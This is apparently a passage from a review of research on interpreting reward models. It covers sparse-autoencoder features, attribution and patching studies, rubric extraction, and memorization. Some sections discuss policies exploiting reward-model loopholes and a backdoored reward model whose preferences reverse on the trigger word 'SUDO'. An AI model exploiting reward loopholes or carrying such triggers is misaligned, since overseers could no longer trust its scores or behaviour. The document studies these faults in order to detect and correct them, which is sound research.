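Strictly speaking, such a policy has diverged from what researchers believed about the reward model after testing it on ordinary answers, not from the reward model itself. Defenders see this as a reason to study reward models more closely, since the fault is present before anyone trains a policy. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a reward model with seven billion parameters and looked for the features most responsible for raising or lowering the score. They then used those features to write an answer by hand that exploited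 the reward model.

This shows that interpretability can help find a loophole, but not that researchers will find the same loopholes as training, which tries vastly more answers than any person could. Reward models may also change while the policy is being trained. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends collecting new human feedback as the agent learns, so that people can correct the loopholes it discovers. If developers follow this advice, an analysis made beforehand will gradually go out of date, and researchers will have to repeat it.

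### A whole language model under a small head

The critics also argue that reward models are just as opaque as policies. A reward model is a language model with a reward head on top, and judging answers well requires much of the knowledge needed to write them.

Suppose two answers to a legal question are equally clear and polite, but one gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim. A reward model that reliably scores the correct answer higher must somehow contain the right deadline. Likewise, a reward model that prefers a working program to one that fails on an empty list must represent some of what the code does. If researchers can't explain how a policy uses such information, there is little reason to think that replacing the last layer would make the explanation easy.

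Splitting the score into parts makes a reward model only a little easier to interpret. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, says that researchers typically treat reward models as black boxes. It describes ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate objectives, as more interpretable, but only in terms of the objectives its designers chose. A low score for correctness tells us which objective an answer failed on, but not how the network recognized the error. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), by Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, likewise warns that reward models can learn behaviours "we do not fully understand".

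One answer is that judging a solution can be simpler than finding one, as in the maze that Swamy and colleagues describe. Judging is no simpler for the filing deadline, because recognizing the right date takes the same knowledge as stating it. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for factual questions and weaker for tasks that require a lot of search or planning.

A more general answer is that explaining one judgement may require understanding only a fraction of the network. Suppose two answers contain the same legal advice, but one also flatters the user. The legal knowledge affects both scores, and much of its effect may cancel when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. To find out whether the reward model favours flattery, the researcher may only have to explain the remaining difference. Many safety questions are similar, because people worried about flattery or deception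 don't need to understand everything the network knows about the law.

Even when the answers differ in their legal advice, the explanation could stop early. A researcher might find a feature that is active when a statement is false and show that it lowers the score, without explaining how the network recognizes false statements. But a feature that seems to mean "false" might really mean "labelers would think this is false", and the two differ exactly where a policy could raise its score by misleading people. To find out which one the feature means, the researcher may have to study the computation that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

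It is also unclear whether this answer favours reward models, because explaining why a policy refused one request may take only a fraction of the policy. For the first claim to hold, the fraction needed would have to be smaller or easier to find in the reward model than in the policy. Nadaf's tests give no strong reason to expect this, since the late layers contributed most to the score but patching often had its largest effects much earlier in the network.

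A reward model might be easy to explain because it relies on shallow cues, such as length or a confident tone, instead of legal knowledge, but a policy can easily exploit those cues. A more accurate reward model would probably need more of the knowledge that is hard to interpret.

### Why simplicity does not identify the true reward

Ng and Russell's view that a reward function is the most succinct description of a task suggests that one could infer a policy's goal by finding the simplest reward that explains its behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this fails when one doesn't know how rational the agent is. The paper describes an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

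Many pairs produce the same policy. For any policy at all, an observer could choose one of these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and always follows this policy | 0 for everything |

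These explanations are absurd but short. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so it is close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a person's wants and biases would take considerably more information.

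Even a sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour has an alternative with the reward reversed. If a planner pursues a reward R competently, adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward gives a planner that pursues −R as badly as possible. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the program for the second is hardly any longer. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how rational the agent is, and watching the agent in more situations may not be enough to tell them apart.

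This affects the reward-result gap, which is defined using a reward inferred from the policy's behaviour. The coin agent's goal could be to move right, or it could be to get the coin, with bad planning that always treats the coin as being at the end of the level. The agent's goal differs from the reward only in the first case. Measuring the gap from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about how competent the agent is.

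Anyone who already has a reward model can still interpret it, since they don't need to infer its scores from a policy. But the result does apply to inferring what people want from those scores. Fitting a reward model means inferring a reward from human choices, which requires an assumption about how rational people are. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people make random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in quality grows. If labelers consistently overrate long answers, the fitted reward model will treat length as valuable. Interpreting the model may reveal this, but not whether the labelers wanted long answers or were misled by them.

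Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer sees only behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can examine the network that produces it. Examining the network may rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour. For example, if the coin agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, as Trinh and Nguyen suspect, the agent can hardly want the coin and be looking for it in the wrong place.

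## Whether a single output number makes the computation easier to trace

A reward model outputs a single number, which makes the last step of its computation easy to analyze, but there is little evidence that this makes the earlier layers easier to trace. Researchers have studied the internals of several reward models since 2024, mostly ones with seven or eight billion parameters.

### What a part adds and what depends on it

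As shown earlier, a reward model's score is the sum of a constant and one term for each part of the network. Each part's term is called its attribution, and it equals w multiplied by what the part adds to the residual stream.

In real networks, rescaling complicates this split. The two reward models that Nadaf studied come from Llama language models, which rescale h just before the head, mainly by dividing it by its overall size, s. Every term must then be divided by s, which depends on all the parts. Suppose an MLP writes 6 along w in both answers of a pair, and s is 2 for one answer and 3 for the other. The MLP contributes 3 points to the first score and 2 to the second, so the split attributes one point of the gap to it, even though it wrote the same amount along w both times. To keep the arithmetic simple, Nadaf leaves out the rescaling when analysing the layers but keeps it when running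 the model, and accepts the small mismatch that results.

Even an exact split may not show what the score depends on. Suppose a toy network has four parts and a score of 5. Part A writes +3 along w. Part B is a backup that writes +3 only when A writes nothing. Part C writes nothing along w, but part D reads C's output and writes +2 in response.

| Part | Attribution | Fall in the score if we remove it |
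|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

The attributions add up to 5, as they should. But someone who relied on them to change the score would start with A, which has no effect, and overlook C.

Removing parts one at a time can mislead too. Removing A or B alone has no effect, yet removing both lowers the score by 3. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures this limit in an idealized case where the output is a cubic polynomial. With two places to patch, patching one at a time cannot detect 30% of the possible behaviour, and with five it cannot detect 71.4%. These percentages match the share of the polynomial's terms that contain more than one variable. A cubic in two variables a and b has ten terms, and three of them (ab, a²b and ab²) contain both. With five variables, 40 of the 56 terms contain two or more. If normal activity counts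 as zero, these mixed terms vanish whenever only one variable changes.

### Two reward models taken apart

Nadaf applied attribution to ArmoRM and to a Skywork model with an ordinary reward head. The inputs were about 695 preference pairs from the RewardBench benchmark: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

One measurement shows how far into the network the preference appears. It multiplies w by the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there, and takes the gap between the results for the two answers. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network in all four categories. In ArmoRM, the category averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

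In both models, attribution ranked the last layer's MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it appeared there nearly as often, and the top ten were almost the same in every category. These results might let a researcher concentrate on the last three layers, but they can't explain what the model treats as unsafe or incorrect, because the top ten hardly change between safety and correctness.

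Patching gave a very different ranking from attribution. Nadaf copied each part's activity from the run on the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one, ranked the 64 parts by the effect this had, and compared that ranking with the one from attribution. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

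In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had attributions of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but swapping their activity did almost nothing. The largest effects came from swapping activity in the first two layers: 30.31 points for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention part. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, saying that other pathways make up for a missing late MLP, while nothing later can repair damage to the early layers.

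This is the best-known result from studying the internals of reward models, but it is weaker than it looks because each model has only three correlations, each from a single pair in a different category. Nadaf acknowledges this, and computing time is a likely reason for the small sample. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. Patching every pair would therefore take about two weeks per model, and testing every combination of two parts on just one pair would take about 16 hours.

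The large early effects are also unsurprising. The first MLP works almost directly on the word embeddings, so replacing its activity comes close to replacing the text. If a swap made the network process the preferred answer exactly like the rejected one, the score would fall by the difference between the two answers' scores, which averaged 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. A change of 30 points suggests that the swap left the network in a state that neither answer would normally produce.

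One reason may be that the library matches the two texts by position. It copies activity from one to the other until the shorter text ends, so a token receives activity computed for whatever token is at the same position in the other answer.

The last MLP shows how much this could matter. Only the rescaling and the reward head come after it, so no other part can make up for a change in its output. If 5.60 is the difference between its contributions to the two answers, swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly 5.60. Nadaf found almost no change. Redundancy cannot easily explain that result, but the copying rule can, because if the rejected text is shorter, copying stops before the preferred answer's last token, the only token the reward head reads. If 5.60 is instead the MLP's contribution to the preferred answer alone, it doesn't measure the MLP's effect on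 the gap, which would be zero if the MLP also added 5.60 to the rejected answer.

Attribution may still be unfaithful in reward models, and the toy network shows how this could happen, but we can't determine from these six correlations how unfaithful it is. A better test would line up the answers by their last tokens and use many more pairs, each differing in only a few words.

Nadaf also writes that attribution and patching disagree more sharply in reward models than in language models that produce text, plausibly because a single output leaves redundant pathways more room to compensate. If so, the single output, which is the main advantage of reward models, would also be a handicap. However, Nadaf reports no such test on a language model in the main text or appendices, so the results don't show whether a policy would do better or worse.

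Nadaf's results on concepts need similar caution. Nadaf averaged the differences between contrasting texts to get one direction each for agreement, confidence, hedging and three other concepts. Adding more of the agreement direction to Skywork's internal state h raised the score in a straight line, by about one point per unit. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction. But the library adds these directions after the last layer by default, where any direction v gives a nearly straight line because adding α·v to h changes w·h by α·(w·v). For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3 times the direction's alignment with w, so it adds almost no information beyond that alignment.

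A direction's slope can even have the wrong sign. In Skywork, the slopes were positive for both confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. Yet when Nadaf compared confident and hedged versions of the same content, Skywork scored the confident ones lower. That comparison used only two pairs, but it directly tested the behaviour that the confidence direction was supposed to explain.

### Features that explain part of a gap

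Knowing that a certain MLP matters isn't very informative, because an MLP has no obvious meaning. Sparse autoencoders produce features that people can label. The hand-written answer mentioned earlier, which exploited a reward model, came from a 2024 experiment with this method.

The researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model built from the language model GPT-J, and obtained about 32,000 features per layer. They used attribution on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps to shortlist 300 features, then removed these one at a time to measure their actual effect on the score. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to remove every feature in turn.

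Many of the influential features were easy to recognize. One responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Several responded to pieces of web addresses and lowered the score so much that an answer with a made-up link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Others raised the score in response to thanks, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably.

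The explanations were incomplete, though. Removing the five most influential web-address features together did not close the score gap between answers with and without links. Removing the four features for thanks brought the score back to that of the plain answer for one wording of the answer but not for another. The researchers also found features for film titles and famous names that they could not use to change scores as expected.

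Several things could explain this. An SAE reproduces the internal state only approximately, and it may spread one idea over many features. Editing the text can also change more than intended. For example, deleting a sentence to shorten an answer also deletes its full stop, and this reward model responded to punctuation.

A reader of the work asked whether SAEs did better than the method people at AI companies already use, which is to read high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing an answer. The researchers thought features could help isolate the cause of a difference in scores, but they had not compared the two methods. The comparison matters because anyone might guess that a reward model gives higher scores to answers that include thanks, and could check this in a minute without SAEs.

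Another reader counted phrases in the training data and found many pairs in which a rule such as "penalize links" would pick the wrong answer. Perhaps the model relies on crude rules only for odd answers and judges ordinary ones more sensibly. The researchers thought this was likely for the phrase of thanks, since as far as they knew the assistant never wrote it in the training data.

The model was weak even for its time, so current reward models may not have the same crude preferences. The experiment shows that influential features in a reward model can be fairly easy to find, but that explaining a whole score gap with them is harder.

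### Building the features into the reward model

Instead of explaining a finished reward model, one can design a reward model whose last step is easier to explain. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this by training an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama model, discarding all later layers, and attaching the reward head directly to the features:

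r = Σ over features (activity × weight)

The design is called SARM. In the larger version, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. A feature's attribution now equals its effect on the score, because no later layer can compensate for its removal. The formula is also exact, whereas adding an SAE to an existing reward model leaves part of the score unexplained.

This didn't obviously reduce accuracy. The larger SARM, with about 4.2 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the trained SAE, so the features seem to help, and not just because they add parameters.

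However, about four billion parameters still lie below the features, and the design doesn't explain them. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller version with the SAE at different depths. It scored 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14, and later layers hardly helped. Much of the computation used to judge answers therefore happens between layers 7 and 14, before the features that people can read.

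These results also make the late layers in Nadaf's analysis look less important. In Skywork, most of the preference appeared along w only near the end, but SARM judges answers about as well with half the network missing. The information needed to judge an answer may be present by the middle layers without yet lying along w. The comparison is only suggestive, because SARM's lower layers were trained for this purpose.

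The features may not match their labels. Zhang and colleagues froze the SAE's encoder and then continued training the layers below it, which can send new signals through old features. GPT-4o labelled the features afterwards from texts that activated them. One feature is labelled "ethical considerations", but the texts listed for it include an ordinary closing line inviting further questions. In the later published version, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a feature labelled "profanity" responds both to a description of a foul-mouthed robot and to "I made a decision to stop cussing". A developer who set the reward model to penalize this feature might also penalize text about giving up swearing.

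Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores on a safety dataset rose, while scores on unrelated data hardly changed. This confirms that the feature is mostly active on the intended topic. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because raising the scores of both answers in a pair by the same amount would leave the preference unchanged. Comparing accuracy on safety pairs before and after the change would be more informative.

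### Removing an unwanted preference

If an explanation of a reward model is right, we should be able to use it to correct the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SteerRM* with the tendency to reward attractive formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers both with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, and in plain text with the same words. They then looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

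The benchmark, RM-Bench, has a hard part, where the wrong answer has better formatting, an easy part, where the right answer does, and a normal part, where the formatting is the same. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models.

| Part of RM-Bench | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hard | +7.3 |
| Normal | −1.0 |
| Easy | −5.1 |

We would expect this pattern if the change weakened a preference for formatting without damaging much else. But most of the problem remained. On average, the six models were 42 points more accurate on the easy part than on the hard part before the change, and about 29 points more accurate after it. Some of the remaining gap may come from other aspects of style, such as length, which the ten features were not chosen to capture.

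Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method without an SAE. At each layer, they subtracted the average difference between the internal states for formatted and plain answers. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. In the Skywork model, accuracy on the hard part rose from 47.3% to 81.5% while accuracy on the easy part fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, so the model strongly favoured plain text. They conclude that separating the state into features is necessary to remove the bias. However, they may have subtracted too much, and a fairer comparison would have adjusted the strength of the subtraction.

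The SAEs came from earlier work on the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' states well only in the first ten layers. After that, the errors grew by orders of magnitude, probably because reward training had changed the later layers. Sun and colleagues therefore searched only the first ten layers, and found most of the formatting features in layers 1 to 3. Early layers could plausibly detect formatting, but the search could not have found such features near the end of the network, where Nadaf saw Skywork's preference appear. Studying those layers would require new SAEs, and Nadaf estimates 8 to 24 hours of computing for each.

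Features found in one reward model did not always work well in another, even one built from the same base model. When Sun and colleagues applied Skywork's formatting features to Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard part but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy part, and the overall average dropped. The two models probably share the features but use them differently to compute scores, so a feature's label from one model isn't enough to determine its role in the other.

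*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines judgements that change when the wording does. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model judged correctly and altered the text until the model preferred the wrong answer. For some pairs, GPT-4o replaced the words to which the score was most sensitive with synonyms. For others, the researchers gave the better answer a warning that it might be harmful and the worse one a reassurance. They also tested a reward model trained on poisoned data to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

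A small classifier that used SAE features could usually recognize the altered pairs. With a Skywork model and a harmlessness dataset, it classified 94.6% of paraphrased pairs correctly, compared with 50.9% for a classifier that used the raw internal states. The raw states contain at least as much information, since the SAE computes its features from them. But both classifiers used averages over all the tokens of an answer. A feature active on only a few words survives this averaging better than a small change in a dense vector, which may explain part of the difference.

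Repairing the judgements was much harder than detecting the changes. Suppressing the features that were unusually active on altered text restored the right preference in only 29.5% of paraphrased pairs and spoiled 14.2% of judgements on unaltered pairs. A learned correction that used all the features did less damage but restored only 20.5%. In another Skywork model, suppression cut accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

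By contrast, suppression restored 95.1% of the judgements affected by the secret trigger word. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes this difference to the trigger word activating a few distinctive features, while paraphrasing has small effects on many. This is encouraging for finding deliberate sabotage. For ordinary flaws, however, features can show that something has changed without showing what made the score change.

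### Nineteen scores with names

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model whose outputs measure qualities they named in advance. They froze an ordinary reward model and replaced its head with 19 new ones, each fitted by linear regression to ratings of one quality, such as honesty, verbosity or code style. A small additional network weights the 19 scores according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from.

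Each head is in effect a linear probe, so a good fit to honesty ratings doesn't show that the frozen network represents honesty. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. Without that step, a high honesty score might have reflected the answer's length instead.

An independent audit tested each score on its own. A score passed if it was higher for the preferred answer in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically reliable.

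| Dataset | Pairs | Scores that passed, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 800 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 |
| HelpSteer2, overall preference | 799 | 18 |

On the Anthropic data, the helpfulness score was higher for the preferred answer in only 43% of pairs. Some pairs in the data record which answer people judged less harmful, and a refusal can be both less harmful and less helpful. A score can therefore measure helpfulness correctly and still fail to predict which answer people chose. The audit also used the first 800 pairs in the file rather than a random sample, so one kind of pair may have made up most of them.

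The audit therefore selected HelpSteer2 pairs that differed clearly in one quality and little in the other four that people had rated. On these pairs, the verbosity score was right 95% of the time, up from 39% on the Anthropic data. The complexity score was right 86% of the time, up from 38%, though on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness score improved less, to 67%, and several other scores, including the one for safety, were slightly better at predicting which response people rated more helpful. Some of ArmoRM's heads were trained on an earlier HelpSteer dataset, so this is a fairly easy test for it.

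Many of the scores rise and fall together. The audit found 25 pairs of scores with rank correlations above 0.7, even though the directions behind the 19 scores were almost at right angles to one another. Suppose one head reads only the first number in the internal state and another reads only the second, so their directions are at right angles. If those two numbers always rise together in real answers, the scores will too. So the geometry of the weights alone can't show whether two heads measure different things.

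Some of the audit's labels are wrong. It reports results for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these is in the list of official names in Wang and colleagues' documentation for the model. The only official readability score is for code. The results for verbosity, complexity and helpfulness are more reliable because those names appear in both lists, but the totals of 1, 17 and 18 are little evidence of whether each score matches its official name.

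The same documentation includes a worked example with a prompt for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.199, goes to the score for code complexity, followed by −0.109 for verbosity. ArmoRM uses exactly these weights, but they don't show why a score for code complexity should count most in judging a list of synonyms.

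## Whether the function a reward model learns is narrow

A reward model with eight billion parameters could still compute something simple. If it mostly favours answers that do what the user asked, run fairly long and use headings, researchers could describe what it rewards in a few lines, even if they could not follow how it computes the score. But its scores may also depend on many tendencies inherited from its base model, and a short description would then leave out much of what matters. SAE studies have not settled this, because the features they find inside the network explain only part of a difference in scores. The studies below mostly compare reward models' inputs with their scores instead.

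### Short lists of preferences

A reward model can learn from a preference pair only through some difference between the two answers. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the differences that matter in seven widely used preference datasets, including votes from Reddit and from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

They used a text-embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. They subtracted one answer's vector from the other's and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the differences. The SAE for each dataset had 32 features, with about four active for any pair, whereas SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands. GPT-5 read five pairs on which a feature was strongly active and described the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". A second model then read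 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the phrase better. The researchers kept the phrase only if these marks tracked the feature's activity.

Next they predicted the human choices from the features alone. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a prediction favours answer A more strongly in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features reached 0.672 on average, while a reward model built from a three-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

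Reducing the embeddings to about four active features lost fairly little. The features kept 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings allowed, which implies that the full embeddings reach only about 80% of the reward model's improvement. So more of the shortfall comes from information that the embeddings lack than from the SAE.

That missing information may be the hardest to describe. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Their result therefore supports the claim that the function is narrow for matters of taste, but they did not test factual questions, like the one about the filing deadline, where the critics' argument is strongest.

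The 67% also comes from the features' numerical activity, which their phrases only partly capture. The correlation between a feature's activity and the marks based on its phrase averaged only 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features had a phrase that passed the test. Still, the phrases partly match the reasons people gave. Some raters had written down why they chose an answer, and a judge matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

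All of this describes the training data, and a reward model may learn something else from it. An experiment by Movva and colleagues connects the data to the model. In the LMArena data, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes chose the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was most active and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. So a single feature was enough to locate a serious fault in the data and greatly reduce its effect on the reward model.

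A short list of preferences that describes one dataset may not describe another. Flippant jokes raise an answer's predicted win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lower it in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Developers often mix such datasets. A reward model trained on the mixture could learn when each preference applies, which would take longer to describe, or it could apply a blend of the preferences everywhere.

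Even a phrase that correctly describes a preference can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. Most of the raters were politically centrist or left-wing, and the examples suggest that they disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize irrelevant remarks or to penalize talk of the environment. Both rules fit the data, but on a question about recycling, only the second would penalize an answer for discussing sustainability.

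*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar analysis to the scores of an actual reward model. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in Anthropic's data for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed the score. They did this for a small open reward model before and after training on these data. All else being equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

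Yet the trained model still gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of the pairs. Many of those pairs may have questionable labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the model's scores had matched it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the scores had matched it neither before nor after. Whether or not the human labels are right, a summary of the human choices would misdescribe many of this reward model's choices.

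### Writing the criteria down

OpenAI's method, called ARGO, works directly from a reward model's choices. Sodhi and colleagues looked for a rubric that makes a judge choose as the reward model does. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed throughout, so only the rubric changes. Training repeats four steps:

1. A policy, which here writes rubrics instead of answering users, drafts a number of candidates.
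2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric earns a score for how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The program rewrites the policy's prompt to include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

The aim is to minimize the average of KL(reward model, judge) over the pairs, computed from each one's probability that the first answer is better. If the reward model's probability is 55% and the judge's is 45%, they favor different answers, but the penalty is only 0.02. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the penalty is 2.65.

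Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models for chat. One learned from population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubrics differed in ways that matter for safety.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra material | Values suggestions that the user did not ask for | Wants the requested answer with few extras |
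| Accuracy | Ranks it below relevance and concrete output | Ranks it near the top and penalizes invented details |
| The user's premise | Prefers answers that accept it confidently | Accepts a clarifying question when one is needed |
| Caution | May penalize refusing to guess | Prefers a short refusal to an invented answer |

The rubric for population A describes concrete output as highly valued "even if" it contains "minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that this could push a policy towards confident answers with errors that only a careful reader would notice. The two reward models scored different prompts and answers, so some of the difference between them may come from the data rather than the raters.

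A third reward model compared web pages with the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, it preferred the page with the better layout even though that page's buttons were broken. The mistake is unsurprising, since the model learned from people's comparisons of how pages look, but the rubric makes it easy to see.

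With a rubric about a page long, the judge agreed with the reward model for population A on about 76% of pairs that were not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. If most of the disagreements are on near-ties, like the 55% case above, the rubric captures nearly all of the reward model's strong preferences, but if many are on pairs like the 95% case, it leaves out many of them. The agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement equally, so it would help to know the rate for pairs with large score gaps. It would also help to know how often the judge agrees with the reward model without a rubric.

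Rubrics trained on the users' recorded choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths over noise in those choices and so gives the rubrics a cleaner signal. If so, a reward model is easier to describe in words than the choices of the people it learned from, which gives some support to the view that the function it learns is narrow.

However, a rubric is short partly because it relies on the judge's knowledge. Applying "be accurate" to a legal answer, for example, requires legal knowledge. Early rubrics for population B contained explicit caps and weights for combining the criteria. Later, simpler rubrics mostly dropped these and left the judge to combine the criteria, and agreement improved. A developer who wants to know what the reward model favours can accept this reliance on the judge, since people also know what accuracy means.

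Agreement also doesn't show that the rubric gives the reward model's real reasons. A rubric that rewards thorough answers could match a reward model that simply favours long ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter test to look for biases. A language model proposes reasons for a reward model's choices on 50 pairs. A reason counts as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice on that pair differed from people's and the reason passes a counterfactual test in both directions on the same reward model. The counterfactual test guards against reasons that sound plausible but don't affect the scores. Each of ARGO's criteria could go through a similar test.

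### Simple rules and memorized exceptions

A reward model may combine a few simple rules with many exceptions from its training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tried to tell these apart. They trained the same reward model, built from a Llama model with one billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. The researchers then compared the probability that the two groups of models gave to the human choice:

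memorization = average probability with the pair in training − average probability without it

If models that trained on a pair give the human's choice a probability of 90% and models that didn't give it 40%, memorization is 0.5. If both groups give it 90%, the models learned enough elsewhere to predict the choice without that pair.

The study used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 chatbots, and 137,000 pairs from Community Alignment. When a pair was missing from training, the models relied heavily on simple cues, favouring answers that were longer, more complex and more compliant. The pairs they got wrong were usually ones that went against these cues, and the models had to memorize them. For example, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models generalized to answers that comply with a request but had to memorize refusals. In PRISM, the most heavily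 memorized pairs were ones where people had preferred a brief answer, sometimes a single word.

Some of what the models memorized had little to do with quality. In PRISM, which chatbot wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of how well the reward models did on a pair. The models never saw the chatbot's name, so they must have learned to recognize its style. In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models were memorizing a trait of this group.

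The models also memorized the pairs that were least useful to memorize. When a user strongly preferred one answer, training on that pair made the models much more confident about it, but a strong preference hardly helped them on pairs they had not seen. A better reward model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorize only the hard ones.

To see how much a limited set of features explains, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward models' success on each pair. It used 84 features of the answers, such as length, politeness and flattery, along with facts about the raters and the conversations. The table gives R², the share of the variation in success between pairs that its predictions explain.

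| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pair in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Pair not in training | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Verhoeven and colleagues take this to show that a relatively small set of features explains much of the reward models' behaviour. That is fair, although 84 features is a lot to keep in mind, and the set includes facts that the reward models were not given directly, such as the raters' level of education. The table also shows that the simple rules explain less on unseen pairs than on seen ones, although one might expect them to explain more where there are no memorized exceptions. But each unseen result is an average over only five models, so it contains more noise, which no set of features could explain.

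The study therefore gives some support to both sides. Length and compliance are easy to state and account for many choices. "Writes like this particular chatbot" is also a short description, but it covers habits that nobody has listed. The results are all correlational and come mainly from one small model, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

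### Scoring every one-word answer

The evidence so far comes from ordinary preference pairs, which can reveal a preference for a feature only if the answers in a pair differ in that feature. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested every possible single-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built from Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Gemma 2, Google's open model family.

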